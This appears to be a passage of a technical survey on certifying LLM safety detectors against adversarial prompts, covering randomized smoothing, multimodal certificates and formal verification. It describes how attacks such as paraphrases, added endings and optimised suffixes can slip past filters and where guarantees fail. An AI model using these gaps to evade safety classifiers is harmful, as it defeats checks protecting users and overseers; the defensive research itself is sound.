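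| Substitutions, d | 1 − β^d | Lower bound on p_adv |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.999 | Vacuous |

If the threshold τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the value Chen and colleagues use, the certified radius is 2. If τ is 0.1, the radius is 0, because one substitution could reduce the average to 0.095. In general, the radius is log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β, rounded down.

A radius of 2 covers about 480 billion variants of a 20-token prompt, but many rewordings lie outside it. For example, the paraphrase that raised Phi-4's estimated harm probability by a factor of about 200,000 was nine word edits from the original.

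Random replacement gives nearly the same bound as masking. An attacked prompt can now produce a text containing an original token, but only if the random replacement picks that token. With β = 0.1 and 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the chance of this is about two in a million. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p_A and any β in the range used here, replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, and that the two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows.

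The radii are small because text is discrete. Adding noise to two similar images produces heavily overlapping sets of noisy images, so an image classifier can have a large certified radius even when p_A is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. But two prompts that differ in three tokens share almost none of their altered versions (0.1% when β = 0.1).

No method can prove a higher bound from p_A alone, because a detector could score texts exactly as in the worst-case packing. Chen and colleagues suggest also measuring the average on other reference prompts, which would rule out many of these unrealistic detectors but make the calculation harder.

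### False alarms from a low threshold

With τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the smoothed detector labels a prompt harmful if it flags at least about one in 22,000 altered versions. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version. Both guarantees depend on a low threshold. Kumar and colleagues show that if erase-and-check required a majority of versions to be flagged, it could not guarantee detection of an added ending longer than d/2. For masking, the bound on p_adv cannot exceed β^d, even if p_A is 1, so with β = 0.1, no threshold above 0.1 can give a radius of even one token.

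Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius at several thresholds, using masking results for three detectors on 50 harmful requests each.

| Threshold, τ | Average radius in tokens |
|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.39 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.15 |
| 10⁻² | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The low threshold makes false alarms more likely. The smoothed detector labels a harmless prompt harmful if the detector flags even one in about 22,000 of its altered versions. Errors by the restoring model could be enough to cause this. In one example, the model changed "hack into" to "log into", and it could cause a false alarm by making the opposite error, changing harmless wording to harmful wording.

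The researchers set the threshold, τ, using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a public set of questions for chatbots. They drew 100,000 altered versions of each prompt. When the detector flagged none of them, the 99% upper limit on the share it would flag was 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they used as τ. They note that because they set the threshold on these same prompts, this is not an independent test of false alarms. They also instructed the detectors to label unclear requests safe, which should reduce false alarms but may let through disguised harmful requests.

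The certificate applies to the exact average, but a service can only estimate that average by sampling. If an attacked prompt has an average of 0.005, the service needs about 600 altered versions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. If the average is only just above the threshold, it needs about 65,000. Taking fewer samples would make the service faster but leave it less protected than the certified radius suggests.

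### Measured radii for safety detectors

To measure the radii, Chen and colleagues turned four language models into detectors by instructing them to classify requests. They tested each on the 50 AdvBench requests used in their attack experiments, with β = 0.1 and a million altered versions per request. The certificate uses the lower end of a one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson interval in place of p_A, which is valid because a smaller p_A can only reduce the bound.

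| Detector | Replacing tokens | Masking tokens | Replacing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The last column is in characters, so its larger numbers do not mean better protection. A radius of 3.84 characters does not cover replacing every letter of a five-letter word.

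GPT-4o's average radius of 2.02 tokens is close to 2.12, the estimated average distance over which the requests stay harmful. For the Llama-3-8B detector, using GPT-4o to restore the masked text raised the average radius from 1.82 to 2.76, beyond that distance. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct the harmful request from context even after the words that made it harmful were gone. The larger radius may therefore include harmless prompts that the detector labels harmful. With Vicuna or Llama 3 restoring the text, every radius was zero because these models did not follow the instructions reliably.

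Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Using a tenth of the samples would have given the same average radii in the comparison of thresholds, but using a hundredth would have reduced the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39.

The 99% confidence applies to each request separately. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 certificates for one detector are valid could be as low as 61%. Dividing the error probability by 50 would correct this. With a million samples, the correction would barely lower the estimate of p_A, though the radius could shrink by one token for a few requests near a boundary.

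A second test was meant to represent attacks that add an ending to the request. The researchers appended 20 copies of a padding string to each request and applied the random alterations only after the tenth token. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens under replacement and 6.57 under masking. These radii are numbers of substitutions within the altered part of the prompt and do not cover every added ending of six tokens, so they are not comparable with erase-and-check's guarantee for endings of up to 20 tokens.

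The larger radii are due in large part to the ten fixed tokens. According to Kumar and colleagues, AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so the detector can often recognise a request from the fixed tokens and flag nearly every altered version, even when β is high.

The settings also limit the radius. If the detector flagged all one million versions, the masking formula would give a radius of 4 for β = 0.1, 7 for β = 0.25 and 14 for β = 0.5. The measured averages were 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35. This test would therefore show little difference between a good detector and a perfect one.

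With β = 1, the average radius is infinite because the detector receives only the first ten tokens. Later tokens cannot affect its label, and a single request with an infinite radius makes the average infinite. This result is not useful, because a short ending can make a request harmless. Chen and colleagues report that, with ordinary masking, their detector labels a question about making a bomb as safe once the user adds "do not answer this question".

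These lower bounds and the upper bounds from adversarial search on the same random defences do not bracket a single quantity, because the certificates concern a detector's label, while the searches measured how often the protected model refused.

### Why the gap widens on longer prompts

AdvBench requests are short, so Chen and colleagues also tested the Llama-3-8B detector on longer prompts, made by repeating each request up to five times. The last column of the table gives the semantic limit described earlier, K − 1, where K is the number of tokens whose information an editor has to remove to make the prompt harmless.

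| Copies of the request | Masking, β = 0.1 | Replacement, β = 0.25 | Smoothing limit, β = 0.25 | Semantic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The smoothing limit is the largest radius that replacement could certify for a detector that is never wrong about harm. With probability β^K, the random alteration hits all K tokens that make the prompt harmful, and an accurate detector should not flag what remains. Therefore

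p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

For masking, putting the highest possible p_A into the bound gives β^d − β^K, which must be at least τ. If K is 3 and β is 0.25, this holds for d = 2 but not for d = 3, so the limit is K − 1, which is also the semantic limit. If K is 16, β^K is negligible, so β^d only has to be at least τ. This holds up to d = 7, although the semantic limit is 15. The table lists the limits for replacement, which are slightly higher.

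Measured radii for replacement stay within about 1.3 tokens of the smoothing limit, so most of the gap on long prompts comes from smoothing itself. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to alterations that ignore which tokens matter, and argue that these are more likely to remove information the detector needs when requests are longer. Going by their formula, the reason may instead be that β^K gets smaller as K grows. Harm is easier to recognise in longer prompts after random alteration, but β^d must still be at least τ.

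A larger β raises this ceiling but damages short requests more. With one copy of each request, masking gives an average radius of 1.82 at β = 0.1 and 1.44 at β = 0.25. With five copies, the average radius is 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25. An alteration rule that spared important tokens might do better on both, but it would depend on the prompt, which makes a proof much harder.

### Insertions and deletions

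The substitution certificates do not cover typos that change the number of tokens, but random deletion can. Suppose the smoothed detector deletes each token with probability ψ, and an attacker has inserted k tokens. With probability ψ^k, the detector deletes all of the attacker's tokens, and the text that remains has the same distribution as if the attack had never happened. Therefore

p_adv ≥ ψ^k · p_A.

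For d substitutions, the argument used for masking gives the bound p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − ψ^d). With ψ = 0.9, p_A = 0.99 and an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the detector's label stays the same after up to six insertions or six substitutions.

The high deletion rate makes an ordinary threshold possible. A classifier may be able to judge the tone of a 200-token film review from the 20 tokens that remain on average. But a harmful request of 16 tokens would be left with one or two, so p_A would probably be far too low for a certificate.

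Earlier methods used one deletion rate for all texts. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the length n:

ψ = max(ψ_min, 1 − k/n).

Here k is the average number of tokens that remain in a long text. With ψ_min = 0.9 and k = 20, the method deletes 90% of a text of up to 200 tokens and 98% of a text of 1,000. The proof is more complicated than with a fixed deletion rate because inserting or deleting a token also changes the rate, but the researchers again reduce it to a knapsack problem.

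Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for reviews, spam and unreliable news. On average, the certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most 2%. The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In a 200-token text, however, each additional permitted edit multiplies that number by roughly a million, so a factor of 10³⁰ corresponds to only about five more edits. They did not test a safety detector, so it is unclear how well the method would work on harmful requests.

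### Text and images together

Many models accept images, and a harmless text can become harmful when paired with a particular harmless image. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for an attacker who changes the text and the image at once. Their smoothed detector randomly alters the text's tokens and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the image.

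Let r be the size of the attacker's change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With masked text, their theorem reduces to

p_adv ≥ β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), where q = (p_A − 1 + β^d)/β^d

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor β^d is the chance that masking hides all the changed tokens. The number q is the lowest average harm score that the detector can have in those cases, given p_A, and the rest of the formula is the standard bound for image noise.

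Separate certificates for text and images can't simply be combined. Suppose p_A is 0.995, β is 0.25, the attacker changes one token, and r equals σ. The bound is 0.245 if only the text changes, 0.942 if only the image changes, and 0.213 if both change. With a threshold of 0.23, each change would be certified on its own, but the two together would not.

Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for text and images, on 400 memes that it classified as unsafe only when text and image appeared together. When the attacker could only add tokens to the end of the text, smoothing the text alone gave an average radius of 3.26 tokens, and smoothing the image alone gave an image radius of 3.99. The joint certificate gave 3.07 tokens and, with one changed token allowed, an image radius of 3.76. When the attacker could change any token in the text, the average text radius was 1.02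 tokens with text-only smoothing and 0.33 with the joint method.

The averages for added endings include only 100 examples for which at least one method produced a certificate, so they overstate the protection of a typical example. The researchers took their threshold from Chen and colleagues, who had calibrated it for different detectors on text alone, so that calibration does not establish how often LLaVA-Guard raises false alarms on harmless images. Each joint certificate took about 500 seconds on one processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

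### Why the guarantee stops at the detector

All of these guarantees cover the label that a filter, detector or classifier gives to an input, not whether the language model behind a detector would respond safely. They give a lower bound on the safe region only for a service that runs the smoothed detector and blocks every prompt it labels harmful. The certificate doesn't apply if the service runs the detector without the random alterations.

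Smoothing could in principle be applied to the language model itself. Let f(z) be the probability that the model's response to an altered prompt z is safe. To keep an attacked prompt inside the safe region, p_adv must be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the harm limit. But the masking bound never exceeds β^d, so with β = 0.1 and one substitution, it can prove at most that the response is safe at least 10% of the time. Proving 99% would require β ≥ 0.99, and the model would then see only about one token in a hundred. Chen and colleagues describe this use of smoothing but certify detectors instead, because a detector can work with a very low threshold.

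SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in the model's own prompts. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the supporting analysis assumes that changing more than a certain number of characters, k, changes the model's behaviour. Suppose an attack adds 100 characters to the end of a prompt and fails if more than four of them change. If the defence changes each character with probability 10%, the attack fails on about 98% of altered copies.

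This conclusion depends entirely on k, which varies with both the attack and the model. An attacker who optimises the ending to withstand random changes may find one that still works after 20 changes, and that ending would fail on less than 1% of copies. The knapsack bound requires no assumption about k, because it uses only the detector's measured average on the prompt.

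## Formal verification inside the model's internal representations

Randomized smoothing treats a detector as a black box, so it can be applied to models of any size. Formal verification instead analyses the model's internal computations. The verifier encloses all permitted inputs in a region of continuous space, calculates where each layer can map that region, and checks whether every possible output has the required property.

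### Pushing a box through a layer

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, uses a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each number. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b. If the inputs have lower limits l and upper limits u, the outputs have

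lower limits W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper limits W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An input with a positive weight contributes least at its lower limit, and one with a negative weight at its upper limit.

Suppose a tiny detector has two inputs, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂), and its harm score is s = h₁ − h₂.

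| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| s | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 |

If the detector flags every score above 0, this calculation proves that it flags every input in the box. The true lowest score is 0.5, but the calculated lower bound is 0.2 because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which occur at opposite corners of the box. With a threshold of 0.3, the calculation would be inconclusive, even though the detector would still flag every input in the box.

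A verifier can resolve such cases by splitting the box into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation on each, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Huang, Wei and colleagues note in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) that methods which always reach a definite answer cannot yet handle networks the size of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018.

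### Boxes around words

To apply this to text, a verifier needs a box that contains every permitted wording. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed each word in a text to change to any word on a short list of similar ones. The model represents a word w by a vector φ(w), so the smallest box around the permitted words has these limits in coordinate j:

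l_j = smallest φ(w)_j, u_j = largest φ(w)_j, over all permitted words w.

If "good" is at (1, 4) and "fine" is at (3, 1), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 4 in the second. It also contains (1, 1), (3, 4) and infinitely many other points, most of which correspond to no word. A proof for the whole box covers both words, but it may fail because of a point that no user can enter.

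The median film review in the study had 10³¹ permitted variants, so one successful proof covered far more texts than anyone could test. The researchers trained small models to keep the calculated bounds tight. These models classified 75% of film reviews correctly under the worst word substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained models and 35% for models trained on extra altered examples. The 75% result therefore depends on training models for verification, which developers of today's chatbots have not done.

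*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes a tighter starting region for character or synonym substitutions, a simplex that contains only weighted averages of the permitted alternatives. In the example above, the simplex would be the line segment between "good" and "fine" instead of the whole box. Most points on the segment still don't correspond to any word.

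### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval propagation passes only the limits of each layer's outputs to the next layer and discards the relationships between them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1. A layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval propagation treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and gives −4 to 4. If the network instead repeats the first layer, the computed range is 64 times as wide as the true range after 12 layers and about 17 million times as wide after 48.

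Better verifiers carry linear formulas in the original inputs through the network, which gives the exact answer in this example. But the transformers behind modern language models contain steps that no linear formula captures exactly. For example, an attention layer computes how much each token draws on every other token by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verifier for transformers. They tested small classifiers of restaurant and business reviews, and measured how far one word's vector could move in any direction without changing the label. They also tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives average distances over ten reviews.

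| Layers | Nearest word that changed the label | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved with linear formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
| 3 | 1.090 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 |

The nearest label-changing word was about as far away with three layers as with one, so the shrinking radii probably reflect looser bounds more than weaker models. The radius proved by the linear formulas was 48% of the distance to that word with one layer, but only 7% with three. The researchers did not attempt BERT because they thought it too hard to verify tightly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval propagation gave no usable result on BERT.

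Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) later tightened the bounds in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* by replacing boxes with zonotopes, regions that track some relationships between coordinates. They reported average radii 28 times larger than the previous best. They also produced the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which every word could change to a synonym, which Jia and colleagues had done only for simpler networks. Huang, Wei and colleagues dispute part of this. They credit the method with greater speed, but not with better results than the strongest version of Shi and colleagues' verifier.

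In 2026, two groups tightened the bounds that verifiers use for multiplication. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2x and also at most 2y. The first bound is exact when x is 0, but far too high when x is 2 and y is 0, where the second is exact. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, but earlier verifiers always used the same weights. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, optimise the weights for each proof. The gain was small on one-layer models, but on six-layer models the proved radius was up to 3.6 times as large. Their proofs covered changes to one word of a sentiment classifier's input. Huang, Wei and colleagues, using similar adjustable bounds, verified 85% of the cases that existing methods had left undecided.

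Longer prompts are also harder to certify. Attention turns its scores into weights that sum to 1. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found the exact worst case for a weighted sum when the verifier knows only the limits on each score, and proved that no method can do better from those limits alone. Yet in artificial tests, the share of cases certified fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. Part of this decline was genuine, because the average margin under the best attack also shrank, from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128. But the proved margin with 128 tokens averaged −0.53, and most of the gap between these two margins came from loose bounds or from attacks that the search missed.

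### The largest language models verified

As of late 2026, the largest language models verified with bound propagation appear to be versions of GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the whole computation of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether the most likely next token stays the same throughout a small box around a text's token vectors. The method certified 45 of 50 texts when the check covered only the 20 most likely tokens, and 20 of 50 when it covered the full vocabulary.

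For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the bounds covered only the attention pattern in one layer. The method certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each text took about 45 minutes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

The results for GPT-2 small are also weaker than full proofs. The method approximates the layers by a linear formula, estimates the formula's error from samples, and doubles that estimate as a margin. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also derive a strict limit on the error, but use the sampled estimate because it is tighter. Their searches found no false certificate in 450 tests on two models, which is reassuring, but the searches could have missed some.

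The size of the box is a more serious limit. The researchers found that it extends only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest vector that a different token would produce. The original text is therefore the only real text of that length in the box, and running the model once gives its next token. Even if the box contained other prompts, the proof would show only that the most likely next token is the same for all of them. The harm probability, p(x), depends on complete responses, which is why the output-tree methods for single prompts follow many tokens.

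### Verifying only the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the accumulation of errors by analysing only the last step of a safety detector. The transformer turns a prompt into a vector x of d numbers, and the last layer computes the score

f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The detector labels the prompt harmful if the score exceeds the threshold, τ. To define a harmful region, the researchers run known harmful prompts through the transformer and draw a box around the resulting vectors. The lowest value of w · x + b in a box with limits l and u is

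z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b,

where the sum runs over all d coordinates. The function σ always increases, so σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If it exceeds τ, the detector flags every point in the box. This is exact because there is only one linear layer and each coordinate of a box can vary on its own.

Take w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and suppose two harmful prompts have vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2). They score 0.92 and 0.99. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so

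z_min = min(2, 6) + min(0, −2) + 0.5 = 0.5,

which gives a lowest score of 0.62, at the corner (1, 2). With τ = 0.48 the box passes. With τ = 0.80 it fails because of a corner that neither prompt occupies. The researchers reduce such empty space by rotating the box to follow the main directions in the data. In this example, a rotated box would shrink to the line between the two prompts and pass at both thresholds. They also tried grouping the vectors into clusters and drawing a box around each.

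Their other method describes the harmful vectors by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. If component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, the probability that a random vector from the mixture scores above τ is

Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − w · μ_c − b) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a single component centred on (2, 1), with variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation, w · x + b has mean 3.5 and variance 5. The probability is then about 95% for τ = 0.48 and 83% for τ = 0.80.

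### Results for three safety classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the harmful regions from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated set of toxic statements about social groups. They tested two thresholds. The "optimal" threshold best balanced detections against false alarms on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records, and the "pessimistic" threshold was the lowest score of any harmful test record.

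Every box configuration failed for every classifier, at both thresholds. The table gives the mixture results, with two other measurements for comparison.

| Measure | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Mixture certificate at that threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmful test records detected at that threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
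| Mixture certificate at that threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The mixture certificates do not match the detection rates. Llama's threshold is the lowest score among its 100 harmful test records. If those records are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of similar records score at least that high, but the certificate gives 80%. BERT's certificate of 100% is too high for real prompts, because at least one of the 10,000 records scored below the threshold.

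This is probably because the mixtures describe the vectors poorly. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between coordinates because there were too many to estimate. The certificates are exact calculations about a fitted distribution, which real prompts need not follow. Running each classifier on the 10,000 records and counting the detections would have given the detection rate to within about one percentage point, without assuming the distribution's shape.

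Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful records and checked how many of 100 other harmful records fell inside them. Llama's single box contained only 23% of these, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. They attribute the low figure to Llama's representations of harm being spread over a very wide region.

The number of coordinates may explain much of it. A new vector falls outside the box if even one coordinate is higher or lower than in all 9,900 records. For a single coordinate the chance is 2/9,901, but Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. If these were independent, the share of new vectors inside the box would be

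(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 44%.

The same calculation gives 86% for GPT-2's 768 coordinates, close to the measured 83%. Even under this favourable assumption, building a box that captures 95% of new vectors for Llama would take about 160,000 harmful records, and the larger box would be harder to certify.

### What a failing or passing box implies

In this study, the single box for each classifier had to fail because it contained known harmful records that scored below both thresholds. These were real misclassifications, but the researchers could have found them by running the classifier on the records, without a verifier. The result for several boxes is harder to interpret, because the clustering method can leave unusual records out of every cluster. Kezins and colleagues also report only one verdict for each set of boxes, so it is unclear how many boxes failed or whether each failing box contained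 a misclassified record.

When all the known prompts in a box score above the threshold, a failing box is weak evidence that any real prompt fails. At the box's worst corner, every coordinate takes its least favourable value at once. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates independently adds a uniformly random value between −1 and 1 to the score before σ is applied. The total for a typical prompt is within about 37 of zero, but at the worst corner it is −4,096, or 111 standard deviations below the average. Real coordinates are not independent, but a prompt at that corner would still be extremely unusual. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot convert a failing point back into text.

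A passing box would prove that the detector flags every prompt whose vector lies inside it, including prompts nobody has written. The proof would not cover harmful prompts outside the box. For Llama, 77% of the unseen records fell outside, even though they came from the same dataset as the records used to build the box. An attacker can also look for wordings with unusual vectors that fall outside it. The researchers note that kinds of harm missing from the original prompts, such as help with weapons, receive no certificate.

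A box that passes verification can still be undesirable. GPT-2's single box contained at least 44 of the 100 harmless test records, so proving that the classifier flags everything in the box would also prove that it wrongly flags those records.

### Connecting regions to sets of prompts

When a box fails, an evaluator still needs another adversarial search to find a prompt whose vector lies near the failing point. The last layer is linear before σ, so a prompt with a close enough vector would also score below the threshold. If the search succeeds, the evaluator can check that the prompt is harmful and run it through the complete service.

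To estimate how much a passing box covers, an evaluator could draw harmful prompts from a stated distribution and count how many fall inside the box. With 23 of 100 inside, the box would cover at least 16% of the distribution at 95% confidence. However, the detector flags every prompt in a passing box, so it would flag at least 23 of the same 100 prompts. Counting the flagged prompts directly therefore gives at least as strong a result and doesn't need the box.

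A proof about untested prompts has to start from a stated set of texts, as Jia and colleagues' does. The verifier would enclose the token vectors of all permitted wordings in a region, bound the transformer's outputs over that region, and apply Kezins and colleagues' formula to the resulting region at the last layer. If the lowest score exceeded τ, the detector would flag every wording in the set. Bounding the transformer is the difficult step, because the input region has to be large enough to include a change of token, and the bounds on GPT-2 small covered less than a tenth of that distance.

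Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a region from five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. It was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual box in some directions, and they used it to certify some attention patterns in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a much smaller version of BERT. The region contains the five paraphrases, which an evaluator can test directly, but probably few other prompts. As the formula is written, the region varies in only four independent directions, while even a ten-token text has 1,280 coordinates in that model. By contrast, Jia and colleagues' boxes contain every combination of the permitted words, the vast majority of which nobody has tested.
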